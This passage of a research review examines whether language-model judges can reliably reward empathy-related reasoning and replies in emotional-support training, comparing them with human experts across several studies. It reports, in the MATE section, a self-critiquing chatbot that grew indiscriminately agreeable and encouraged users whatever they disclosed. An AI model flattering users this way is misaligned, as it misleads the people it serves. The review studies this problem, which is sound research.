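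In the backward task, 150 prompts gave the emotion, and the model had to infer the outcome and the appraisals. All four models connected positive emotions with meeting one's goals. They were less reliable on responsibility, and Llama's ratings of it didn't differ significantly between emotions. The models also tended to explain anger and disappointment by the same outcome, in which the character cooperated and the other person did not. They rarely chose the outcome in which both people broke the promise, although it can also cause disappointment.

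The weakness on responsibility matches the CAREBench results, even though the designs are very different. Small or older models produced all of these scores, and newer ones would probably do better. The accuracy figures also depend on an answer key that Yeo and Jaidka derived from theory. According to their table of predictions, someone who cooperates and is betrayed could feel anger, disappointment or regret. A test that accepts only one emotion per story may therefore mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

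The backward task resembles judging. To assess "the seeker is angry because the friend forgot on purpose", a judge has to check whether the cause fits both the emotion and the message. If it treats anger and disappointment as having the same causes, it will miss cases where a policy model labels the emotion as one but gives a cause of the other.

### Following beliefs through a conversation

CAREBench and the Prisoner's Dilemma stories use short texts that present the whole situation at once. In a support conversation, the supporter learns about the situation gradually and has to keep revising their understanding of it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied this kind of revision using six recorded conversations, with 1,142 utterances in total, between a person searching a building and a director who guided them by voice with a partly incorrect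 map. After every utterance, three models and a pair of people updated a record of what each speaker believed, intended and had agreed to do, using only the transcript. Another record, made with access to video of the search, served as the reference.

A language model then checked each record against the reference for beliefs that contradicted it, missing updates, and unsupported beliefs, which the reference neither confirmed nor ruled out. The table gives the total counts for the six conversations. Its last column gives the share of reported errors in the first conversation that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz confirmed by hand.

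| Record made by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | Reports that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 73% |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 79% |
| People | 958 | 383 | 233 | 52% |

The clearest difference is that people added the fewest unsupported beliefs. When one speaker said only "yes", Gemma added a belief, absent from the reference, about what the searcher knew of the layout. The equivalent in emotional support would be to conclude from the birthday message that the seeker feels neglected by all their friends. That claim is plausible and the message doesn't contradict it, so a judge that looks only for contradictions would accept it.

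The other comparisons are less reliable, because each model judged its own record and Claude judged the human one. Nearly half of the errors Claude reported in the human record for the first conversation were not real errors, so the table probably makes the human record look worse than it was. Gemma reported only one omission in its own record, which could mean that the record was almost complete or that Gemma failed to notice what was missing. The hand check can't settle this, because it covered only the errors the judges reported. It measures precision but not recall, and recall matters more for a reward judge.

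Some errors were also unavoidable because the video showed things that neither speaker mentioned. Beliefs about rooms and boxes are easier to verify than feelings. The study shows that models can add unsupported claims when they follow a conversation, but it does not show how often they would do so with a seeker.

### The gap between experiencer and observer

The missing information in emotional support is often in the seeker's mind. In CAREBench, observers tended to overestimate how urgent an event was for the writer who had experienced it. They also named fewer emotions than the writers did and rated negative feelings as slightly less intense. They chose a few labels, including "lonely" and "guilty", more often than the writers did.

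Models have some of the same limits. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study of social media posts, models did better than strangers because they found more of the emotions the posts' authors felt. Their recall was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for strangers of the author's own age group, gender and race. Precision was 0.38 for both, so the emotions the models named were no more likely to be right.

Newer models still have difficulty with thoughts that people don't express. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer these notes from the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partial overlap, their inferences averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. The score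 for reactions was low even though the models could usually also see the person's next message. Jin and colleagues point out that several reasons or reactions are often consistent with the same conversation, and the right one may depend on facts only the user knows. A language model assigned the scores, and few of the conversations would have involved distress.

The gap may be smaller for events that matter a great deal to someone. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested whether models of observers' emotion labels could predict what speakers reported about themselves. Agreement on how pleasant the feeling was averaged only about 0.3 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was between 0.6 and 0.8 for material that was personally significant to the speaker. Support conversations are usually about things that matter to the seeker, so agreement may also be higher there. But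 agreement on how activated or calm the speakers felt was close to zero overall, and knowing that a feeling is unpleasant isn't enough to tell anger from sadness.

Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4's appraisals were closer to observers' appraisals than to those of the people concerned. Testing such a judge only against observers' labels would overstate its accuracy.

### When observers disagree

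Observers also disagree, and a useful judge would recognize when a message allows several readings. Sun and colleagues tested this with four of the smaller models, but not with GPT-5.2 or Claude. They sampled each model's ratings repeatedly and compared the spread with that of the five observers. Qwen 3.5-9B best predicted which of the 22 statements would divide observers, but its rank correlation was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The other three scored between −0.06 and 0.09. Qwen identified the most disputed statement for 5.4% of the accounts, compared with about 4.5% by chance. Adding appraisal reasoning to the input raised its correlation to 0.27. Five observers give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

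Describing the observers' personalities and backgrounds to the models had mixed effects in CAREBench. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) found more benefit from such information, especially for Qwen2.5 models. Even so, the best model in its main comparison estimated the spread of people's ratings only somewhat better than a baseline that always gave the most common rating, with an error of 0.74 compared with 0.88.

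A reward judge may therefore label two kinds of claim "wrong". Some, such as the claim that the friend remembered the birthday, are wrong on any reading. Others, such as the claim that the seeker is disappointed rather than hurt, may only differ from the answer most observers would choose. A judge that gives +1 or −1 penalizes both equally, and the penalty in the second case trains the policy model to prefer the most common interpretation. The model would then be more likely to misunderstand a seeker who sees the event differently from most people.

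## Models assessing their own reasoning

A policy model can act as its own reward judge, which avoids running a second model. In the birthday example, it could score only its reply or judge each reasoning step. A longer procedure is to criticize the output ("'It's fine' may be hiding disappointment"), revise it, and score the revised version.

The main reason to hope that models can assess their own reasoning is that checking an answer may be easier than producing one. *VeriHarness* (2026), which uses a model to verify its own work on long tasks, notes that a checker can concentrate on one claim, compare attempts that disagree, and look up evidence that the attempts left out. Some of these advantages apply to emotional support. If a model concludes in three attempts that the seeker is hurt and in a fourth that they are neutral, the disagreement shows which step to examine. But there is usually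 no further evidence to look up. The best evidence would be the seeker's answer to a question, which the judge can't ask during training.

The main reason to doubt a model's assessment of its own reasoning is that the model may repeat the misreading that caused an error and so miss the error. A model that took "it's fine" literally when it wrote the second step will probably take it literally again when it checks that step. In CAREBench, models' own appraisal reasoning made most of their later predictions worse, so an early mistake can also affect later steps.

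### Training on self-assigned rewards

In the original self-rewarding method, from 2024, a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, and then repeats the cycle. This improved instruction following, but it worked poorly in mathematics and sometimes lowered performance there.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a score for a whole solution is too coarse and unstable. When they tested GPT-4o as a judge, its agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 for scores of whole solutions and 0.88 for choices between two candidate steps. So in their method, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them. It adds the candidate that wins most often to the solution, and later trains on the contrast between that candidate and the one that wins least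 often.

After three rounds, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter one. When whole solutions were scored instead, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger one lost 1.3. Most of the larger model's gain under the new method came from two small competition tests, where it answered eight more questions correctly. It gained about 1.3 points on average on the other four tests.

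The models learned to judge before they began training on their own rewards. Zhang and colleagues first trained them on about 4,200 comparisons with explanations, which raised the smaller model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8% and the larger one's from 73.4% to 95.6%. The later rounds changed these figures by about a point at most. The comparisons came from a reward model trained on human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the reward model. They tested the judges on comparisons selected in the same way, which probably left out many of the hardest cases.

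Developers could use this initial training for emotional support if people label enough steps. They could also use the comparisons, but if all six candidates wrongly call the seeker neutral, one of them still wins and the model trains on it. In mathematics, developers would eventually notice such a problem because accuracy on test questions would stop rising, but support conversations have no answer key to check against.

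### Criticism before scoring

*Third-Person Appraisal Agent* (Hong, Sun and Chen, 2025) uses one model's evaluation to guide another in inferring emotions. A Mistral model reads a line of dialogue, explains how the speaker appraises the situation and chooses an emotion. A Llama model then gives two rewards, one for the emotion label and one for whether the explanation fits the emotion. If the label is wrong, the Mistral model considers other possible emotions and tries again, for up to five rounds. The attempts and their rewards become training data for the Mistral model.

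Accuracy on 700 test lines rose from 48.1% to 54.6%, compared with 51.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence for model judges, because the evaluator receives the correct label and only has to compare it with the prediction. The rewards also made little difference. Removing the label reward lowered accuracy to 54.3%, and removing the explanation reward lowered it to 54.1%, differences of two and three test lines. Removing the retries lowered accuracy much further, to 48.5%, but the retries also relied on the correct label, which a support conversation doesn't provide.

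In *MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o exchanged answers to 33 increasingly personal questions with 29 young adults in South Korea. It then did the same with 53 others, but criticized and rewrote its own drafts before sending them. Its instructions were to sound more natural, to offer empathy only when the user's concern matched its assigned persona, and to avoid agreeing indiscriminately.

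With self-critique, the chatbot's tone became much more natural. A measure of colloquial wording rose from 0.24 to 1.09, and formal wording almost disappeared. But expressions of agreement also rose, from 0.12 to 0.20, despite the instruction. Among participants whose chatbot had a persona similar to their own, 10 of 16 found it too positive or agreeable, compared with 1 of 13 without the self-critique. They felt it encouraged them no matter what they disclosed. The amount of agreement can't fully explain these complaints, because it also reached 0.20 with dissimilar personas, where fewer people complained.

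The two groups contained different people and the prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which instruction caused the problem. It also involved no scoring or training. Still, the self-critique improved wording, which a model can assess from the draft alone, but failed to keep agreement tied to what the user had said. Participants who received the rewritten replies felt closer to the chatbot after the first of three stages but no longer did by the third, so a reward based on early impressions would have missed this failure.

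### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

The closest direct evidence on empathy-related reasoning comes from COMPEER. People labelled reasoning steps written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, and Wang and colleagues then tested both models as judges. Qwen2.5-VL caught only about 2% of the wrong steps.

This result is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test of self-assessment. Wang and colleagues didn't separate the steps by which model wrote them, so Qwen2.5-VL may have missed GPT-4o's errors just as often as its own. The Qwen2.5-VL model that judged the steps had 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't state the size of the one that wrote steps, so the two may have been different models. Most importantly, InternVL3, another judge in the same test, did almost as badly, although it had written none of the steps.

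*PEER*, a revised version of the paper, mentions only GPT-4o as the model that wrote the steps, and it tests newer judges. The table gives their wrong-step recall.

| Judge | Situation | Emotion | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 2.9% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| MiMo-VL | 7.2% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Keye-VL1.5 | 15.6% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.3% | 19.0% | 23.2% |

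GPT-4o had the lowest recall on the emotion step, as expected if it shared the misreadings it was judging. But InternVL3.5 had lower recall than GPT-4o on the other two steps. The test set contains only about 430 wrong steps across all three kinds, so the gap between these two judges on emotion is probably about five steps. Low recall is common among judges that didn't write the reasoning they assessed, and these figures can't show whether having written it lowers recall further.

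Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite support dialogues, then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to rate the results. GPT-4o rated its own rewrites no higher on average than DeepSeek-V3 did. However, nearly all the ratings were close to the maximum of 3, so any preference GPT-4o had for its own rewrites would have been hard to detect.

Clearer tests exist in other fields. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six small models. Each model then judged all the wrong answers, including its own, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each writer's errors were to accept, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer. A judge that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% to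 93% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found much less self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where a judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model, and replaced the judge's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question. The judges often preferred this answer too. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control. The share was close to zero in mathematics, but about a fifth in instruction following and a third in a test of truthfulness.

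The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that the judge had answered badly. If the judge misunderstood a question, it was likely to misjudge both inferior answers, so the misunderstanding largely cancels out, leaving mostly a preference for its own output. Jin and colleagues also included other models' errors on questions that the judge could answer correctly, so their result includes the effect of the judge's misunderstandings. That effect is probably the larger problem for a reward judge, and hiding the author's name won't remove it.

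Telling a judge who wrote each answer seems to have little effect on its self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, disclosing this reduced self-preference by about 8%, though one would expect it to rise. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers, so using another model from the policy model's family as the judge may not reduce this bias.

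A judge from another model family is a better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of questions with known answers and found that checking by a model from a different family helped most and self-checking helped least. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

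Larger models differ in how they judge individual steps of difficult mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct regardless of which model wrote them.

Changing how a model checks its reasoning can also help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own unfinished output, even though they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. Developers can partly avoid this by presenting the reasoning in a new prompt as text to assess. But the models Jin and colleagues tested still accepted 71% of their own wrong answers in a fresh prompt. Jin and colleagues reduced such mistakes by having the model work out what would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that detail with both answers hidden. In the birthday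 example, the model might check whether the message shows that the birthday mattered to the seeker. The method would help less where the message leaves this unclear.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

These cross-model comparisons come from medicine, mathematics and general questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another study of self-preference, lists dialogue among the tasks that still need investigation. To find out whether models overlook their own errors in empathy-related reasoning, researchers would need to have several models judge both their own reasoning and each other's.

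Six models could each write the three reasoning steps for the same conversations. Trained people would label every step, and seekers would report their emotions where possible. Each model would then judge all the steps in a fresh prompt that doesn't identify the model that wrote them. The labels have to come from people because model judges can share biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's self-description, but human ratings did not.

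The models should also be similar in ability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which judges catch more easily. A strong model might therefore seem to favour its own reasoning only because its errors are harder to see.

The researchers would compare each judge's wrong-step recall and false rejection rate on its own steps with its rates on other models' steps. They would then repeat the comparison using only cases where two models had made the same mistake, such as calling the same seeker neutral. If a judge overlooks its own errors more often overall but not in these matched cases, the cause is a shared misreading, and a different judge or better evidence should help. If the difference remains in the matched cases, the judge is probably responding to its own style, and paraphrasing the steps before judging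 them should reduce the difference.

The study would be affordable. Suppose a judge catches 20% of other models' wrong emotion steps but only 10% of its own. If a quarter of the steps are wrong, about 400 emotion steps from each of the six models would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People would have to label about 2,400 steps in total, compared with roughly 16,400 for Wang and colleagues. The matched comparison would need more labeled steps, because models only sometimes make the same mistake.

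## Agreement between model judges and human experts on finished replies

Several large studies have compared model judges with people on finished replies, which are easier to collect than labelled reasoning steps. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers measured different things. Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) found that models rate empathic communication almost as reliably as experts do. Three other recent studies found that model judges give inflated scores or overlook problems that people notice.

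### The four studies

Kumar and colleagues used 200 conversations in which one person describes a difficulty and another responds. They took 50 from each of four data sets, each with its own framework of questions for rating the supporter.

| Framework | Conversations | What raters score |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers | Empathy, relevance and fluency, from 1 to 5 |
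| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, each with one reply | Emotional reactions, explorations and interpretations, from 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a person's recorded account of a complex situation | Nine items, including how understood the reply would make the person feel and how much practical advice it gives, from 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute live chats about a problem at work | Three good habits, such as encouraging elaboration, and three bad ones, such as dismissing emotions, from 1 to 5 |

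Three of the researchers rated every conversation, answering 21 questions in all. Two are senior communications professors, and the third trained with one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions after reading a guide to empathic listening and three examples with expert scores. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating.

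These two figures aren't quite comparable, because a median of three ratings contains less noise than one person's rating and so is easier to agree with. If the experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert as good as the others would score roughly 0.66 against the median, slightly above Gemini. Coders in communication research also normally practise together until they agree, whereas these experts worked only from a brief overview. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat 0.58 as a lower bound on what experts can achieve.

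Agreement also depended on the model. Gemini's figures were lower in a supplementary comparison than in the main one. In the supplementary comparison, median agreement across the 21 questions was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. When the models reasoned in writing before scoring, the median fell to 0.48 for Gemini but rose to 0.57 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-4o.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MentalAlign-70k, a data set built from 1,000 single messages to a counsellor. Each message has ten replies, nine by language models and one from the original counselling data. Three people with psychiatric training and four model judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. All four judges gave higher empathy scores than the experts, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on average. The experts spent five to ten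 minutes on each message and its replies, and 80 to 170 hours in total, which suggests that only one expert rated each set. If so, the study has no measure of agreement among experts to compare with the judges' agreement.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had four answers, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an online therapist. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it, and nine models then rated the same answers. The professionals gave an average overall score of 3.4 out of 5. GPT-5 also averaged 3.4, while the other eight models averaged between 3.9 and 4.8.

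In *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote short Japanese dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers rated each of 100 dialogues per model. Gemini gave every dialogue by OpenAI's o3-pro the maximum score of 5 for general empathy, while the crowdworkers' scores averaged 4.03.

### Inflated scores and rankings

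A judge with inflated scores can still be a useful source of reward. For example, adding 0.7 points to every output's score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Inflation is harmful when it varies between outputs, or when so many outputs get the maximum score that the judge no longer distinguishes between them.

To distinguish these cases, Badawi and colleagues used both forms of the intraclass correlation. Consistency compares the ordering of the sources, and absolute agreement compares the scores themselves. The ranges below cover the four judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

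| Quality | Average inflation | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
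| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

On empathy, the judges ranked the sources much as the experts did but gave very different scores. On relevance and safety, even their rankings often matched the experts' poorly. Badawi and colleagues suggest that rating these two qualities requires expertise the judges lack. For safety, another possible reason is that the experts gave every model a high average score, between 4.46 and 4.96, which left few differences to detect.

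The consistency figures for empathy overstate how well the judges agree with the experts. Badawi and colleagues averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations and then compared the nine averages. This tests whether a judge can identify which system is usually more empathic, but a reward judge has to compare several replies to the same message. The published averages also imply that the experts gave the original counselling replies only 2.8 for empathy, far below the 3.6 to 4.6 they gave the models. A judge that captured little more than this gap would still seem fairly consistent, which probably explains why the estimates are so uncertain. GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

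The mean squared errors that Badawi and colleagues report imply that a judge's empathy scores for single replies typically differed from the experts' by almost 0.9 points, even after subtracting the judge's average inflation. Part of this is noise in the experts' own ratings, but the difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models.

Model judges also gave many replies the maximum score. In one published example, a seeker describes constant worries and negative thoughts about their body. Human raters gave the nine model replies six 3s, two 4s and a 5 for empathy, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave all nine a 5. If these replies formed a GRPO group and either model's empathy score were the only reward, every advantage would be zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores for GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.98, so at least 98% of those replies received a 5. At that rate,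 every reply would get the same score in about 92% of groups of four.

In *CounselBench*, the judges' scores were also closer together than the experts'. The table shows the average overall scores from the experts and from three of the judges.

| Source of answers | Professionals | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 3.92 | 4.67 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.79 | 4.57 |
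| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 3.43 | 4.10 | 4.89 |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 3.17 | 3.79 | 4.33 |

GPT-5's scores aren't inflated on average, but they understate the differences between sources. The gap between the best and worst sources is 1.69 points in the professionals' ratings and 0.82 points in GPT-5's. A newer judge may therefore have the right average and still reward better answers too little.

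Li and colleagues conclude that the judges' rankings diverged sharply from the professionals', and point out that every judge preferred Gemini's answers to GPT-4's. That preference is weak evidence of divergence, because the professionals rated the two almost equally and the difference was not statistically significant. All nine judges also agreed with the professionals that Llama's answers were the best. The disagreement about the therapists' answers is more serious, because the professionals rated them well below GPT-4's, but five of the nine judges rated them at least as high as GPT-4's.

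In the Japanese study, the scores from the judge, Gemini, were further apart than the crowdworkers' scores. Gemini scored dialogues from Swallow, a small fine-tuned model, at 2.30 for general empathy, while the crowdworkers scored them at 3.16. Gemini also scored o3-pro at 5.00 and a DeepSeek model at 4.25, although the crowdworkers rated the two almost equally, at 4.03 and 4.04.

Within each model's dialogues, Gemini's scores for general empathy correlated with the crowdworkers' at 0.46 for Swallow, 0.61 for another small model and 0.72 for DeepSeek. For o3-pro, She and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation because all the scores were 5. The correlation for how well the supporter in these dialogues responded to the patient's specific emotion was only 0.16. This is worrying for training, because a policy model that improves will produce more dialogues like o3-pro's, which this judge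 could hardly tell apart.

### Visible behaviour and inferred feelings

How well experts and models agree depends heavily on the question. The table gives weighted kappa for some of the questions that Kumar and colleagues used.

| Question | Experts with one another | Gemini with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explorations (does the reply try to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
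| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Would the reply make the seeker feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations (does the reply communicate an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings?) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding of the seeker, which is the closest these frameworks come to the emotion step. Fluency was an exception, because it had the lowest agreement even though judging it requires no inference about feelings. This may be because few of the replies were hard to read.

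Gemini did better than the experts on some of the questions that divided them. On "Interpretations", two experts agreed at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median of three ratings tends to follow the two that agree, so Gemini's agreement of 0.59 with the median probably means that it applied the same reading of the question as those two experts. Kumar and colleagues blame the disagreement on an unclear definition. If they are right, a more precise question could make both human and model ratings more reliable.

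The questions about how a reply would make the seeker feel (understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen) seem to be an exception, with agreement among experts between 0.55 and 0.65. But for eight of the nine questions in that framework, answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation, so the experts were probably recording one general impression several times. That impression may be reliable, but their agreement doesn't show that they could judge understanding separately from warmth.

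Across all 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree with the experts more where the experts agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.17 for crowdworkers. Expert agreement is so far a reasonable first guide to which questions a model can answer, but the question about dismissing emotions is a clear exception.

### Who wrote the replies and who rated them

The favourable result in Kumar and colleagues' study may not carry over to the outputs of a policy model. People wrote all the replies in the study, and for three of the four data sets the researchers deliberately included some that crowdworkers had rated highly and some that they had rated poorly. Kappa tends to be higher when replies differ more in quality. Replies by current models are often similar in tone, so a judge has to make finer distinctions between them.

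The judges' main problem seems to be leniency towards weaker answers, whoever wrote them. It is less clear that they simply favour text written by models. In *CounselBench*, the nine judges overrated the therapists' answers most, scoring them 1.4 points higher on average than the professionals did. They overrated Llama's answers by only 0.4 points, but these had less room to rise because the professionals had already given them 4.29. The judges also overrated the middling answers from Gemini and GPT-4, by 1.1 and 0.8 points.

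In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and their median agreement with the experts was only 0.33. The models' ratings usually fell between those of the two groups, so a model that seemed generous compared with experts would seem strict compared with crowdworkers.

One reply included the sentence "Being alone is difficult". The experts saw a weak sign of understanding in it because it paraphrased what the seeker had said. A crowdworker gave the reply the maximum score for understanding but justified the score with a different sentence, in which the supporter mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. The crowdworkers for that data set had up to an hour of training, which wasn't enough to make their judgments match the experts'.

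This makes the result for o3-pro more striking, because even crowdworkers scored its dialogues lower than Gemini did. She and her colleagues read the dialogues where the scores differed most and prompted Gemini to explain its ratings. Gemini had given higher scores for politeness, accurate information and suitable advice, while the crowdworkers cared more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's distress. For example, o3-pro pointed out a patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. This is sensible advice, but it puts more pressure on someone already struggling. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small selection of dialogues and on Gemini's account of its own scores, which may not describe how it reached them.

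She and colleagues also argue that a judge should be more capable than the models it rates. Their results fit this view, since Gemini agreed least with people about the strongest model's dialogues. But they tested only one judge, and those dialogues also varied least in quality, which lowers correlations for any judge.

Even professionals apply different standards. When Li and colleagues had raters score the same 64 answers, those with one to three years of counselling experience gave an average empathy score of 3.58, while those with more than ten years gave 2.97. The 0.61 difference is about as large as the smallest inflation that Badawi and colleagues measured for empathy. A model judge's scores could therefore seem inflated or well calibrated depending on which experts the researchers recruit.

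### Rare and serious errors

A judge can rate general quality well and still miss the few replies that would hurt a seeker. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest this. Experts agreed with one another at 0.49 about whether a supporter had dismissed the seeker's emotions, but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.17. In the supplementary comparison, no model scored above 0.14 on this question with either type of prompt. The experts agreed more closely on the same conversations, so a shortage of dismissive replies can't fully explain the models' low scores.

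Dismissive replies can sound friendly. In one conversation, the supporter answered, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treats the seeker's problem as something everyone has. The crowdworkers were divided, and one thought it validated the seeker's emotions.

Li and colleagues tested error detection more directly by asking both the professionals and the judges to copy out any sentences that contained unauthorized medical advice, factual errors or toxic content. The table covers five of the judges and shows what share they found of the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged.

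| Judge | Medical advice (61 sentences) | Factual errors (102 sentences) | Toxic content (111 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 36% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 45% | 0% |

These figures resemble wrong-step recall, and most are very low. GPT-5, whose overall scores were closest to the professionals', found only one of the 111 toxic sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 factual errors, but all of them were in the therapists' answers rather than the models'.

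The results for toxicity probably make the judges look worse than they are. Li and colleagues define toxic content to include dismissive or stigmatizing language, but their prompts for the judges used only the word "toxic", so the models may have looked for insults and threats. The professionals' flags are also a noisy standard. They flagged 453 sentences as toxic, but about three quarters of these had a flag from only one of the five raters. A sixth professional would therefore also have missed many of the 111 sentences, though surely not nearly all of them.

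More specific instructions seem to help. In the second part of *CounselBench*, ten professionals wrote 120 questions, each meant to provoke one of six failures, such as recommending medication or relying on unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered them, and professionals marked whether each answer contained the targeted failure. Eight model judges did the same after reading a description of the failure and an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1 of the eight, at 0.50, and its accuracy was 70%.

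About 26% of the answers contained the failure, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 74% of the time. None of the eight did better, but Claude was still far more useful than such a judge. If the F1 refers to answers with the failure, the two figures imply that Claude caught about 57% of them and wrongly flagged about 25% of the others. In the notation used earlier, *r* − *f* is about 0.32, which is enough for a reward to favour the better answers. The false alarms would still be a problem, because the professionals found no failure in more than half of the answers Claude flagged. Most of these labels came from a single professional, so they can't show how much better another expert would have done.

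### Errors that a good reply can hide

None of these studies showed the raters or the judges any reasoning behind a reply, so they didn't test whether a judge would notice a mistake in that reasoning. In the birthday example, an expert using the Lend an Ear framework would probably give the reply a good score for encouraging elaboration. A judge that gave the same score would agree perfectly with the expert, but neither would have detected the misreading.

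Sometimes a wrong inference appears in the reply. One seeker in *CounselBench* wrote that her husband wanted a divorce but kept changing his mind about whether to work things out. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer referred to his "ultimate decision to leave", and one of the professionals objected that this assumed the divorce was final. A careful judge could catch the error by comparing the answer with the message. But many supportive phrases fit almost any unhappy seeker. "That sounds really hard" suits someone who is angry, ashamed or lonely equally well, so a judge can learn very little from it about which emotion the supporter inferred.

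The questions about understanding don't solve this problem. "Demonstrating understanding" measures how far the supporter used paraphrasing to show understanding, but a model can paraphrase a message accurately and still be wrong about the feeling behind it. Repeating "you said it's fine" would show that the supporter had listened but would also repeat the mistake.

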